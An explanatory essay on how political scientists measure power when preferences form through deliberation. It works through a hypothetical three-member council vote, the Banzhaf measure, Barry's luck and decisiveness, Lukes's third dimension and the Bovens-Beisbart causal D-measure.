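# Measuring power when preferences are formed through deliberation

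## Power, preferences and deliberation

Political scientists and economists usually measure a person's power by how far they can change an outcome, such as the result of a vote, given what everyone in the group wants. But people do not always know what they want before they deliberate, that is, before they form or revise their views by exchanging and weighing reasons with others. Someone who is good at changing other people's views this way may have a good deal of power that the usual measures leave out.

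In a hypothetical council committee, Anna, Ben and Clara decide by majority vote whether to close a street to cars. At the start of the meeting, Anna supports the closure and the other two oppose it. Anna makes her case and the three discuss it. Ben had thought the closure would drive customers away from the shops, but he drops this objection after hearing figures from a similar street. Clara considers for the first time that children walk along the street to school. The closure passes 3–0. It would have passed 2–1 even if Anna had switched her vote at the last moment, but without her arguments it would have lost 2–1. A measure of power that counts only votes gives all three members the same score, despite Anna's influence on the other two.

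### Having power and using it

Power here means an agent's capacity to make a difference to an outcome, whether or not the agent uses it. Anna had this capacity before she spoke, and would have had it even if she had stayed silent. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh 2025) illustrates the difference between having power and using it with the philosopher John Stuart Mill, to whom Victorian law gave arbitrary power over his wife. Mill deplored this power and perhaps refused to use it, but he still had it, because he could have got his way if he had wanted to.

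Abizadeh defines power a little more narrowly, as the capacity to obtain what one might want. On this definition, a man who takes out his wallet to give alms, and so attracts a thief, helps to cause the robbery but exercises no power. Similarly, if Anna argued so badly that she drove a wavering colleague to the other side, she would change the result without exercising power.

An old distinction separates power to bring about outcomes from power over other people. *The Grammar of Social Power* quotes a well-known formula for power over others: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Anna's success with Ben seems to fit this formula, but many people would hesitate to say she had power over him when she only showed him some figures.

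### Pivotal votes and the Banzhaf measure

The study of voting power starts from a simple voting game. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2021) defines this game as a set of players who each vote yes or no and a rule that assigns a result to every combination of votes. A proposal passes if everyone votes yes and fails if everyone votes no. An extra yes vote can never turn a passing proposal into a failing one. Because of this last condition, a vote never works against the side it is cast for, whereas an argument can, as in the case of Anna's bad argument.

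A voter is pivotal if changing her vote, with all other votes unchanged, would change the result. The American lawyer John Banzhaf built a power measure on this idea in 1965, and the British scientist Lionel Penrose had proposed essentially the same one in 1946. Banzhaf took power in a legislature to be the ability to affect outcomes. *Voting Power* (2012) sets out his calculation, which divides the number of vote combinations in which the voter is pivotal by the total number of possible combinations, $2^n$ for $n$ voters.

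For the committee of three it is quicker to fix the votes of Ben and Clara and ask whether Anna's vote matters:

| Ben | Clara | If Anna votes yes | If Anna votes no | Anna pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | passes | passes | no |
| yes | no | passes | fails | yes |
| no | yes | passes | fails | yes |
| no | no | fails | fails | no |

The other two votes split in two of their four combinations, so Anna scores 0.5. By the same count, so do Ben and Clara.

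The measure is useful when votes carry different weights, because a voter's power may not be proportional to their weight. Abizadeh and Vetta give the example of four voters who hold 5, 4, 3 and 2 votes, with 8 needed to pass a proposal. Checking every combination of voters gives scores of 0.625, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125, respectively. The voters with 4 and 3 votes have equal power, and the voter with 5 has five times as much as the voter with 2.

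These numbers rest on two assumptions, which Bovens and Beisbart (2008) state in *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters*: voters vote independently of one another, and each is equally likely to vote yes or no. Together they make every combination of votes equally probable. The assumptions isolate the power that a voter has from the rules alone, whatever the voters prefer, and are not meant to describe real committees. In *Mostly Sunny*, Kurz, Maaser and colleagues (2018) contrast this "a priori" analysis, which deliberately ignores past patterns of preference, with "a posteriori" analysis, which uses them. Researchers disagree about which of the two measures power. Both require the two inputs that Laruelle and Valenciano (2005) identify in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, a voting rule and a probability for each combination of votes.

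Anna's committee breaks the first assumption, since Ben and Clara voted as they did because of what she said. She is an opinion leader, someone whose view or vote causes others to adopt the same one. Replacing the tossed coins with realistic probabilities lowers her score. Her vote is pivotal only if Ben and Clara split, and the more thoroughly she persuades them, the less likely they are to do so. Once they are almost certain to vote yes, her chance of being pivotal is close to zero.

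Abizadeh and Vetta have a different complaint about pivotality. In a 3–0 vote no one is pivotal, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody helped to bring the result about. Their own measure therefore gives partial credit. It considers the three 2–1 votes that would have led to the same result, notes that each member is pivotal in two of them, and credits each member with 2/3 for the unanimous vote. This seems a real improvement as an account of what votes do, but it leaves the present problem where it was, because Anna, Ben and Clara all get 2/3. The Banzhaf measure has other critics' marks against it too: Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, list five conditions that a measure should satisfy when some voters hold a veto, and find that it fails four. (Their own measure passes all five.)

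### Success without making a difference

The political philosopher Brian Barry asked in the title of a 1980 article whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. His point was that people can get what they want without doing anything about it. Lukes and Haglund (2005) quote his definitions in *Power and Luck*. A person's luck is her chance of getting the result she wants if she does nothing about it, and her decisiveness is how much her effort raises that chance. The more opposition she can overcome, the more power she has. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

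Success is getting the outcome one prefers, whether or not one helped to bring it about. In Barry's equation, it is the sum of decisiveness and luck. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) gives the equation a precise form for voting, where being decisive means being pivotal and success means getting the result one voted for. In the committee of three with coin-toss votes, Anna fails only when both colleagues vote against her, which happens a quarter of the time, so her probability of success is 0.75. She is pivotal with probability 0.5, and the remaining 0.25 is luck, when both colleagues vote as she does.

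In these figures, twice the chance of success equals one plus the Banzhaf score. *Success versus decisiveness* proves that this rule holds for all voting procedures only when every combination of votes is equally probable, so some theorists were wrong to infer from it that success and pivotality are a single quantity on two scales. Even when all combinations are equally probable, a voter's chance of success can depend on how she votes when her chance of being pivotal does not. If the committee required unanimity, Anna would be pivotal with probability 0.25 whichever way she voted, because her vote matters only if both others vote yes. Her chance of success would be 0.25 if she voted yes and 1 if she voted no.

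Barry's scheme gives a strange result for the street closure. By the time of the vote, both colleagues agree with Anna and her own vote is superfluous, so the voting version of the equation attributes her success entirely to luck, even though she persuaded them half an hour earlier. The votes don't distinguish her from a resident who wanted the street closed, stayed at home that evening and was lucky in the ordinary sense.

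Some theorists doubt that luck and power are so clearly distinct. Abizadeh describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out before he says a word. He gets what he wants without trying, which is surely a sign of his power. Lukes and Haglund add that chance alone is a poor explanation when outcomes match the same people's interests year after year, especially if those people have helped to shape what everyone else believes.

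### What deliberation changes

*Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) defines deliberation as a procedure of communication, typically before a collective decision, whose design promotes substantive, balanced and civil discussion. This fairly undemanding definition does not require participants to reach agreement. They may talk first and vote afterwards, as Anna's committee did.

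Ben's preference changed in the meeting because he revised a factual belief, his estimate of how the closure would affect the shops. He wanted them to do well both before and after the discussion. Clara may have kept all her beliefs about traffic and trade, but she began to consider a reason she had overlooked. Both formed a new preference, or ranking of outcomes, and someone who saw only the rankings before and after could not tell the two cases apart. Rankings can also change with much less thought, for instance when people copy a respected colleague.

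How often this happens is an empirical question. List thinks discussion can change people's opinions but shouldn't be expected to produce consensus. He finds more promise in the idea that people who still disagree may come to agree on what they disagree about. Suppose the committee could also close the street during school hours only. The three options then form a line from open to fully closed. Members' preferences are "single-peaked" if each member has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. A member who ranks the school-hours compromise last breaks this pattern. Without the pattern, majority preferences can form a cycle, in which majorities prefer a first option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

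List and three co-authors tested the idea on nine organised deliberations covering thirteen issues, from energy provision in Texas to the future of the Australian monarchy. Preferences tended to be closer to single-peaked afterwards. The change was larger on issues to which the public had paid little attention, and larger among participants who came out better informed. This suggests that learning caused part of the change, though people who learn a lot in a weekend may differ from the rest in other ways.

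List also describes a formal model in which preferences are an output. A function takes everybody's rankings before deliberation and returns everybody's rankings after it. He then imposes five conditions:

- The function accepts any combination of starting rankings.
- It returns proper rankings.
- It preserves unanimity where there was unanimity at the start.
- It does not always ignore a person's own starting ranking.
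- What people conclude about any two options depends only on how people ranked those two options before.

With more than two options, the only function that satisfies all five conditions is the one under which nobody changes their mind. List responds that the last condition is probably too strict, because what a person learns about a third option can reasonably affect how she compares the other two. Without that condition, however, participants may be able to influence one another by misreporting their own preferences, and counting votes would not detect this influence.

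### How a deliberative poll works

The nine deliberations in that study were deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. The descriptions by Fishkin and Luskin and in Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* give the following procedure:

1. The organisers draw a random, representative sample of the public and poll it on the issue.
2. They invite members of the sample to a weekend of discussion, and send them briefing materials that set out the arguments for and against each proposal.
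3. At the event, participants discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators. The organisers assign people to the groups at random, according to a flyer from Stanford University.
4. Each group draws up questions, which competing experts and politicians answer in plenary sessions.
5. The participants answer the original poll questions again.

The organisers count more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, and some of the shifts they report are large. In South Korea in 2011, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%. In Sofia in 2007, the share who thought that the Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%, but the share who thought that Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease rose from 60% to 69%. The organisers chose these examples, which are therefore a poor guide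 to the typical size of the effect.

Stanford University interprets the changes as the conclusions that the public would reach if it were better informed and more engaged. That may be right, but the figures don't show who influenced whom, which is the important part for anyone interested in power. The people who wrote the briefing materials, a persuasive expert, the moderators, or one talkative participant in each group might have caused the changes. Some polls include a control group that does not deliberate, which helps to separate the effect of the weekend from the effect of the news. This comparison does not show how much each person in the room contributed.

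The first question is whether a power measure can treat preferences as fixed, meaning that no agent's action can change them, when some agents have power precisely because they can change preferences. The second is where AI systems fit. A chatbot has no vote and sits on no committee, but it can discuss politics with very many voters, and if their views shift, it is far from obvious whose power that is. The third is whether it makes sense to compare persuaders as different as Anna and a chatbot on a single scale of persuasive capacity, meaning how far each could change the views of a stated audience on a stated issue under stated conditions.

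## What is gained and lost by holding preferences fixed

The usual measures don't count Anna's influence on Ben and Clara because they take preferences, or the votes that express them, as a fixed input. Theorists have defended and attacked this choice, mostly in a dispute about the European Union that had little to do with persuasion. They disagreed about whether a measure of power should use preferences at all and, if so, whose.

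### Power as an ability

In the 1990s the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis objected that measures like Banzhaf's leave out what governments want and how they bargain. Suppose a federal government can pass a law if at least one of two provinces agrees. Counting pivotal positions gives the government 3/4 and each province 1/4. But the government can offer one province almost nothing for its consent, and the province will accept because the government can otherwise turn to the other one. It seems odd to say that such a province has a third as much power as the government.

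Braham and the economist Manfred Holler answer the objection in a chapter of *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success* (Braham 2004). They argue that power is an ability to affect outcomes, so a measure of someone's power must leave out that person's own preferences about the outcome. They call this principle the "core theorem" of power measurement, though they admit it isn't formally a theorem. By this principle, each province's ability to refuse counts as power, even if neither would ever want to refuse.

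Braham and Holler's main illustration puts Robinson Crusoe on an island with a solar-powered laptop, on which he can read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera. He dislikes Wagner and always reads, but it would be absurd to conclude that he is unable to watch the opera. Like Abizadeh, Braham and Holler separate having power from using it: salt is soluble even if it never gets wet. But if Crusoe's aversion were so strong that he could not choose Wagner under any circumstances, they would say that watching the opera was never one of his options.

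On this view, a player's power lies entirely in the "game form", which consists of the players, the strategies open to each, and a rule that assigns an outcome to each combination of strategies. Preferences still matter for predicting how people will use their power and for judging what it is worth to them. Braham and Holler quote Thomas Hobbes's remark that an able military commander fetches a high price in wartime and a low one in peacetime, although his ability to wage war is the same in both.

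The principle excludes only the preferences of the person whose power is being measured. Braham and Holler explicitly set aside the role of other people's preferences, so their argument is compatible with a measure that counts Anna's effect on Ben's preferences. But a game form has no obvious place for that effect, because it includes Ben's vote as one of his strategies and nothing that would explain why he chooses it.

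### Power as sensitivity

Napel and Widgrén (2003), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, bring preferences in. They ask how far the outcome would move if a player did, or wanted, something slightly different. For illustration, suppose that Anna's committee must decide how many hours a day to close the street, and that each member has a favourite number and prefers results closer to it. Majority voting then leads to the middle one of the three favourites. If Anna's favourite is $\lambda_1$ and her colleagues' are $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$, with $\lambda_2 \le \lambda_3$, the outcome is

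$$x^*(\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\lambda_3)=\begin{cases}\lambda_2 & \text{if } \lambda_1<\lambda_2\\ \lambda_1 & \text{if } \lambda_2\le\lambda_1\le\lambda_3\\ \lambda_3 & \text{if } \lambda_1>\lambda_3\end{cases}$$

Anna's power is the rate at which this outcome changes as $\lambda_1$ changes. If Ben wants 2 hours, Clara wants 8 and Anna wants 5, the committee settles on 5. If Anna wanted 5.5 instead, it would settle on 5.5, so her power is 1. If she wanted 10 hours, the committee would settle on 8, and it would settle on 8 if she wanted 11 too, so her power would be 0.

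These figures describe power in a particular decision. To measure power in advance, Napel and Widgrén average over the preferences the players might have. In a yes-or-no vote where every voter is equally likely to want either result, this average is the Banzhaf score, apart from a scaling factor. Unlike that score, their method also works for more complicated procedures. In one of their examples, a chair makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal to five voters, four of whom must accept it. Each person's favourite policy is a random point between 0 and 1, and the policy stays at 0 if the proposal fails. On average, a small shift in the chair's favourite moves the outcome by 0.625 times as much, and a small shift in a voter's favourite moves it by 0.15 times as much. By this measure, the chair has more than four times as much power as a voter.

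Braham and Holler object that a preference-based measure of power confuses having an ability with exercising it. Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reply that a player's own preferences can affect what other players let her do. Their example is the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi. What he could buy with his oil money depended on what other governments thought he wanted to do with imported chemicals and engineering parts. When he changed his mind, the US government changed its response, which changed his options.

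Napel and Widgrén also doubt that there is a sharp line between being unable and being unwilling. A claustrophobic person never takes the lift, and neither does someone who is keen on exercise. Braham and Holler would count the lift as an option only for the second person, although strong dislike shades gradually into phobia. Finally, Napel and Widgrén point out that measuring a capacity takes more than establishing that it exists, since capacities can differ in degree, as the solubility of salts does.

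The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Napel and Widgrén agree that power concerns outcomes, not the satisfaction people get from them. They also agree that one can ignore a player's own preferences when these hardly affect what others do, as in a general election between parties with given platforms. Braham and Holler seem right about the provinces, because accepting a bad deal is different from being unable to refuse it. But the Gaddafi example shows that finding out what a player can do sometimes requires knowing what he wants, or what others think he wants.

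Neither side disputes that Napel and Widgrén let other players change their strategies, but not their preferences, when one player's preferences change. This matters more for Anna's case than the points in dispute. Napel and Widgrén mention in passing that a lobbyist might cause the initial change. Their measure would attribute the resulting shift in the outcome to the player whose mind the lobbyist changed, and the lobbyist would get no score because the lobbyist is not one of the players.

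### Varying one person's preferences

Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, try to settle the dispute by treating the measured person's preferences differently from everyone else's. They study "strategy-proof" decision rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Such a rule, $\phi$, turns everyone's reported preferences into an outcome. Take the preferences of everyone except person $i$ as given and call them $R_{-i}$. Then let $i$'s own preferences, $R_i$, run through the whole set of possibilities, $\mathcal{R}_i$. The outcomes that result are $i$'s menu:

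$$\text{Menu}_i=\{x : x=\phi(R_i,R_{-i})\ \text{for at least one}\ R_i\ \text{in}\ \mathcal{R}_i\}$$

In a yes-or-no vote, a pivotal voter has a menu of two outcomes and any other voter has a menu of one. A voter's average menu size is therefore one plus the probability of being pivotal. In a committee of three where each member votes by coin toss, it is 1.5.

This largely satisfies both camps. The person's menu contains everything she could bring about, whatever she wanted, so it does not depend on her actual preferences. But it does reflect the real obstacles that other people's preferences put in her way. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, two leading theorists of voting power, had warned that a measure which includes all such real-world factors drifts from "who can get what" to "who does get what". Basteck and Lojkine reply that their measure still captures what a person can get, because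 it varies her own preferences. That seems right, although the method applies only to strategy-proof rules and so has a narrower range than the sensitivity approach. It also does not cover cases like Gaddafi's, in which other players respond to what they believe a player wants. Basteck and Lojkine hope that later work will allow for such responses.

The framework also measures power over other people. In one example, three people choose among three objects in a fixed order, and the second and third choosers both like object a best, b next and c least. If the first person takes a, the second gets b; otherwise, he gets a. Her menu for him therefore contains a and b. She has power over him because she can change which objects are left for him, although she cannot change which one he would like to have. The framework captures power over others only when it works by changing the options available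 to them.

### What happens when Anna persuades her colleagues

In the original yes-or-no vote on closing the street, Anna is in favour, and Ben and Clara start out against. The table shows the result of applying a measure after the discussion, depending on how many colleagues Anna has persuaded.

| Whom Anna persuades | Final vote | Result | Pivotal voters | Anna's menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1–2 | fails | Ben and Clara | fails |
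| Ben | 2–1 | passes | Anna and Ben | passes, fails |
| Ben and Clara | 3–0 | passes | nobody | passes |

If Anna persuades Ben, both of them are pivotal, and the measure cannot distinguish which of them persuaded the other. If she persuades Clara as well, nobody is pivotal and Anna's measured power falls to zero, the same as if she had persuaded no one. Applying the measure before the discussion doesn't help, because both colleagues oppose her at that point and every option available to her ends in failure.

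Averaging over possible votes doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that Anna persuades each of her two colleagues independently with probability $p$. She is pivotal if she persuades exactly one of them, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$. The closure passes if she persuades at least one, which happens with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. Once $p$ exceeds 0.5, becoming more persuasive lowers her score. For example, when $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the closure's chance of passing rises from 75% to 99%, but Anna's chance of being pivotal falls from 50% to 18%.

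The sensitivity measure has the same problem in the version with hours. Suppose Anna wants 10 hours, Ben wants 2 and Clara wants 4, so the committee would settle on 4. Anna convinces Clara that 7 would be better, and the committee settles on 7, making the closure three hours longer. Yet Anna's sensitivity score is zero both before and after the conversation, because a small change in her preferred number would not have changed the outcome at either time.

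Each of these calculations correctly describes what Anna could do with her vote, or with different preferences of her own, if her colleagues' preferences stayed as they were. But the results do not measure all her power over the decision. A better measure has to allow for the effect of Anna's behaviour on other people's votes, as the causal measures in the next section do.

### Success and the source of preferences

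Anna gets her way whenever she persuades at least one colleague, so one could measure her success instead. In 1999, Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt proposed a similar measure, an index based on how close outcomes come, on average, to a player's favourite outcome. Napel and Widgrén object with the example of a group of boys deciding how to spend their afternoons. The leader makes a proposal and the group votes on it. The leader's little brother may come along but has no vote. Because he often likes the same things as his brother, the outcomes are closer to his wishes than to those of the boys who vote, so the index gives him more power than it gives them.

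In that story the boy's preferences happen to resemble his brother's. Braham describes a slave whose preferences perfectly track his master's. The slave always gets what he wants, although he may be powerless. If the master has deliberately shaped the slave's preferences, the slave gets a perfect score on a measure of success because the master's influence over him is complete.

Basteck and Lojkine give a formula that helps show what goes wrong. If a person's preferences are completely random and independent of everyone else's, her chance of getting her first choice equals the average size of her menu divided by the number of possible outcomes. For a member of the committee of three, this is 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75, as in the coin-toss calculation. The slave has a menu of one outcome, so in a yes-or-no decision he would succeed half the time if his preferences were independent of his master's.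 He succeeds every time only because his preferences depend on his master's.

A success score is hard to interpret unless we know where the preferences came from. Braham acknowledges this with the example of a man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint. In one sense the man gets what he wants, because he wants to stay alive. Braham concludes that any judgement about success has to take account of the source of the preference, but he leaves open how to do so.

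### Lukes's third dimension

Steven Lukes had made this problem central to the study of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He argued that political scientists focused too much on who wins open disagreements. Others had already pointed out that people can exercise power by keeping issues off the agenda, for instance if the chair of Anna's committee never lets the closure come up. Lukes added what he called a third dimension, in which people exercise power by shaping what others believe and want, so that no disagreement arises. He thought this kind of power could be the most effective of all, and it leaves no open conflict for an observer to record.

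One of Lukes's examples was Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago adopted pollution controls in 1949. Gary, where a single company, U.S. Steel, dominated the economy, did not adopt them until 1962. To count the delay as an effect of the company's power, one has to assume that the people of Gary would otherwise have demanded cleaner air sooner. Lukes readily accepted this assumption because people would generally rather not be poisoned.

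In most cases it is much harder to identify what people would otherwise have wanted. Ben opposed the closure before the meeting, so compared with his earlier view, his preference changed because of Anna. But without the meeting, he might have read the same figures in the local newspaper the next day and changed his mind anyway. By that standard Anna made less difference, and perhaps none. One could also ask what Ben would want if fully informed. If he would want the closure, Anna moved him towards his informed preference.

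Lukes appealed to what people would choose if they could form their preferences relatively free of other people's power. But everyone grows up under some influence, and an analyst can always claim that people would "really" want whatever the analyst approves of. The third dimension can still be real, but a claim about it is only as good as the evidence for what people would otherwise have wanted. For a single event, such as a weekend of discussion, a randomly chosen control group can provide good evidence of what the participants would have thought without it, but no comparable group exists for a lifetime in a company town. A control group also couldn't settle whether Anna did anything objectionable by giving Ben accurate figures, which is a question for a later section.

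### Citizens, elites and American policy

The same issue affects one of the best-known studies of political influence. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, examined 1,779 policy issues on which pollsters had surveyed Americans between 1981 and 2002. For each proposed change, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among those at the 90th percentile, whom they used to represent economic elites. They also recorded the positions of major interest groups and whether the government adopted the change within four years. They used regression to estimate how strongly each group's preferences predict policy, holding the other groups' preferences constant.

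Considered alone, the preferences of average citizens predict policy fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64 (each predictor runs from 0 to 1). When the regression also includes elites and interest groups, the coefficient for average citizens falls to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the coefficients for elites and interest groups are 0.76 and 0.56. The drop is so large because average citizens and elites often want the same things (the correlation between their preferences is 0.78). In Barry's terms, average citizens are often successful, but mostly through luck.

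In a later reply excerpted on Election Law Blog, the two political scientists called some of the criticism of their study sensible. The findings call for caution partly because the two groups' preferences are so similar that their effects are hard to separate. People at the 90th percentile are also affluent rather than rich, so they may be a poor guide to what the very wealthy want.

Suppose, though, that the estimates are right and that elites also shape what average citizens want. Persuading the public would still add little to elites' influence over these policy decisions because, on these estimates, the public's preferences hardly affect those decisions. If a one-unit change in elites' preferences moved those of average citizens by $b$ units, the total effect of elites on policy in a simple linear model would be $0.76+0.03b$. Even with $b=1$, the total would be only 0.79.

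If elites helped shape what average citizens want, agreement between the two groups would mean something different. Citizens who get the policies they want would no longer be lucky in the ordinary sense, because elites would have helped produce their satisfaction. In Lukes's view, this influence would be part of the elites' power, even if it left policy exactly as it was. It might also explain why some proposals never became prominent enough for pollsters to ask about them, which would leave those proposals out of the data.

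Ordinary citizens could also influence elites. If a citizens' movement convinced affluent voters that some policy was unjust, and the government responded to those voters, the regression would attribute the change to elites and give average citizens a coefficient near zero, even though they had started it. The regression holds other groups' preferences constant, so it can't count any influence that works by changing them. After a 3–0 vote, Anna is in the same position as these citizens.

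### When preferences can reasonably be held fixed

Despite these failures, fixed preferences, or none at all, are the right choice for some purposes. Napel and Widgrén give the example of choosing fair voting weights for countries in the EU's Council of Ministers. The weights will apply to decisions that nobody can foresee, made by governments that haven't yet been elected. A country should not get fewer votes because its present minister is persuasive or happens to agree with the majority. Ignoring preferences works here as a "veil of ignorance" that keeps such temporary advantages from affecting the weights.

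This defence holds as long as the question is what the rules alone give each member. It is weaker when the question is how much influence people will actually have under each rule, because rules affect what a persuader can achieve. If Anna persuades each colleague with probability 0.6, the closure passes 84% of the time under majority rule, where she needs only one of them. If the committee required unanimity, she would need both, and it would pass 36% of the time. The Banzhaf score also falls, from 0.5 to 0.25, but it falls equally for all three members and does not reflect Anna's skill. Rules may also determine who speaks first, who writes the briefing papers and who gets to speak at all, and comparing only how two rules count votes leaves out any such differences.

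Holding preferences fixed can also be sensible over short periods. If a legislature votes tonight and everyone has already decided, current preferences are the best guide to who can change the result. How short the period must be depends on the setting. Napel and Widgrén note that an election can quickly replace a social democratic minister with a right-wing conservative, and that news of a mad-cow disease outbreak has quickly changed governments' views on farming and trade. In Anna's committee, preferences changed within a single meeting. The choice to hold preferences fixed should depend on whether anyone can still persuade the voters between the measurement and the vote.

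The most interesting defence of holding preferences fixed separates deliberation from voting. List describes a "mixed model" of democracy, in which people first talk and then vote according to the preferences that result. A measure of voting power can treat those preferences as fixed because it applies only after the discussion has ended. On this view, measures like Banzhaf's were never meant to describe the discussion, which needs a different tool.

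This is a good defence if one wants to know whether the vote gives equal weight to everyone's considered views. In Anna's committee the vote does, since all three members have the same voting power. The defence fails if the score for the second stage is used to measure influence over the whole process. It is no help where discussion replaces voting altogether, because all the influence is then exercised in the first stage. List mentions the Quakers as one of the few organisations that manage to decide by consensus in this way.

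Even when a group votes, how its discussion is arranged can decide the result. List discusses a model by Perote-Peña and Piggins that combines discussion and voting. In it, one person can persuade another only if their preferences are already similar enough. The "persuasion cost" is how similar they must be. If it is high, nobody changes their mind. If it is low enough, people who correctly rank the options can persuade the whole group, whatever its members thought at the start. But this requires a carefully designed procedure that specifies who talks to whom and in what order. Whoever designs that procedure may have a great deal of power over the outcome without voting.

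The two stages can also be hard to keep apart in practice. People who want to win a vote have a reason to concentrate their arguments on colleagues whose votes could change the result, so the voting rule affects the discussion that comes before it. The discussion also makes votes depend on one another. As List points out, it may make each voter's judgement more reliable but less independent. Suppose there is a correct answer and three independent voters each have a 70% chance of finding it. Their majority is right 78.4% of the time. If two of them copy the third, this falls to 70%. If discussion instead leads all three to a shared view that is right 80% of the time, they do slightly better than the independent voters.

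## Measures that count influence on other people's views

When voters influence one another, the chance of being pivotal is no longer a sensible measure of power. *Discussion topic* (Machover 2007) illustrates this with an example by George Wilmers. Five people decide by majority vote, and at least four of them always vote the same way. The 12 possible combinations of votes are equally likely. No single voter can change the result, so each has zero chance of being pivotal. Machover thinks it would be absurd to conclude that none of them has any influence.

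Bovens and Beisbart simplify the example so that all five always vote alike, half the time yes and half the time no. They then ask how the agreement arises. One voter might be an opinion leader whom the other four copy. If she voted differently, so would they, and the result would flip. Or the five might share a political outlook and vote alike without copying one another. The votes would be the same in both cases, so a measure that uses only the voting record can't identify who has power.

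### The D-measure

Bovens and Beisbart's solution, the D-measure, needs a causal model, which specifies whose vote affects whose. The calculation for a given voter has five steps:

1. Suppose that she votes no. Find the probability that the proposal passes, taking into account what her no vote suggests about the other votes.
2. Switch her vote to yes, as if something outside the model had intervened. Let the votes that she influences respond, and leave everything else as it was.
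3. Find the new probability that the proposal passes, and subtract the old one.
4. Repeat the exercise in the other direction. Suppose that she votes yes, switch her vote to no, and find how much the probability of rejection rises.
5. Average the two differences, weighting them by how often she votes no and how often she votes yes.

Write $V_i$ for the vote of voter $i$ and $V$ for the result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then

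$$\begin{aligned}D_i={}&P(V_i{=}0)\,\big[Q_i^0(V{=}1\mid V_i{=}1)-P(V{=}1\mid V_i{=}0)\big]\\&+P(V_i{=}1)\,\big[Q_i^1(V{=}0\mid V_i{=}0)-P(V{=}0\mid V_i{=}1)\big]\end{aligned}$$

$P$ stands for ordinary probabilities and $Q$ for probabilities after the switch. The superscript on $Q$ is the vote she cast before it.

Bovens and Beisbart compare measuring a voter's influence with measuring the effect of a medical treatment. People who choose a treatment may differ from those who refuse it, for instance in social class, so the difference between their survival rates can be misleading. The useful comparison is between the same people with and without the treatment. In the D-measure, a yes vote corresponds to the treatment, and the proposal's passing corresponds to survival. When voters are independent and equally likely to vote yes or no, the D-measure gives the same scores as Banzhaf's.

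### Three judges

Bovens and Beisbart illustrate the measure with three judges who decide by majority. They call the judges Scalia, Thomas and Ginsburg, using the names of US Supreme Court justices only as labels. Each judge votes yes half the time. Thomas watches Scalia and votes the same way 90% of the time. Ginsburg votes independently of both.

| Judge | Chance of passing if the judge votes no | Chance after a switch to yes | D-measure |
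|---|---|---|---|
| Scalia | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Thomas | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Ginsburg | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.1 |

If Scalia votes no, the proposal passes only if the other two both vote yes, which has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If he switches to yes, Thomas will probably follow him. The proposal then fails only if Thomas and Ginsburg both vote no, which again has probability 0.05, so it passes with probability 0.95.

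For Thomas, the probability of passing also starts at 0.05, because his no vote is a strong sign that Scalia voted no too. But switching Thomas's vote doesn't change Scalia's, which is still no with probability 0.9. The proposal now fails only if Scalia and Ginsburg both vote no, which has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it passes with probability 0.55. Ginsburg's vote matters only when the other two disagree, which happens 10% of the time. Starting from yes votes gives the same three differences.

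The causal model is essential for distinguishing Thomas's influence from Scalia's. Proposals pass in 95% of the cases where Thomas votes yes and in 5% of the cases where he votes no, and the percentages are the same for Scalia. Someone who looked only at these frequencies would give both men a score of 0.9.

If Scalia and Thomas still agree 90% of the time, but only because they have similar political views, switching Scalia's vote no longer affects Thomas, and the scores become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The D-measure concerns the effect of changing one person's vote, but Bovens and Beisbart accept that it is also reasonable to call two like-minded judges more influential together than two who vote independently. To reflect the advantage of belonging to a bloc, they suggest dividing each score by the total of all the scores. Scalia and Thomas then each have a share of 0.45, up from 0.33 when all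 three judges are independent.

The five voters who always vote alike are a harder case. If one leads the others, she scores 1 and they score 0, which seems right. But if they vote alike because of shared views, switching any one vote only turns 5–0 into 4–1, so everyone scores 0 again. The D-measure therefore gives the result Machover found absurd unless some voters influence others.

### Persuading everyone

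If Thomas and Ginsburg both always copy Scalia, he scores 1 and they score 0. Anna, who persuaded both of her colleagues, is in Scalia's position. The closure would certainly have failed if she had opposed it, so her D-measure equals its chance of passing when she supports it. If her chance of persuading each colleague rises from 50% to 90%, her score rises from 0.75 to 0.99, even though her chance of being pivotal falls. Ben's and Clara's scores each fall from 0.5 to 0.1.

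Some voting theorists would reply that voting power is the power people have through their votes, which excludes Anna's arguments. Bovens and Beisbart answer that people often make their intentions known before a vote and others follow them, so one can measure the effect of an intention to vote yes, including its effect on other people. This doesn't quite fit Anna, since a colleague with the same intention and no arguments might have persuaded nobody. It would be cleaner to keep her vote fixed and vary whether she speaks. The same causal reasoning applies, and here it gives the same number, because the closure also fails if she votes for it in silence.

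The D-measure can also be negative. If Thomas and Ginsburg dislike Scalia so much that they always vote against him, he scores −1 and each of them scores 1. Whenever he changes his vote, the result changes in the opposite direction. Negative scores are useful for studying persuasion, because a bad argument can drive listeners to the other side.

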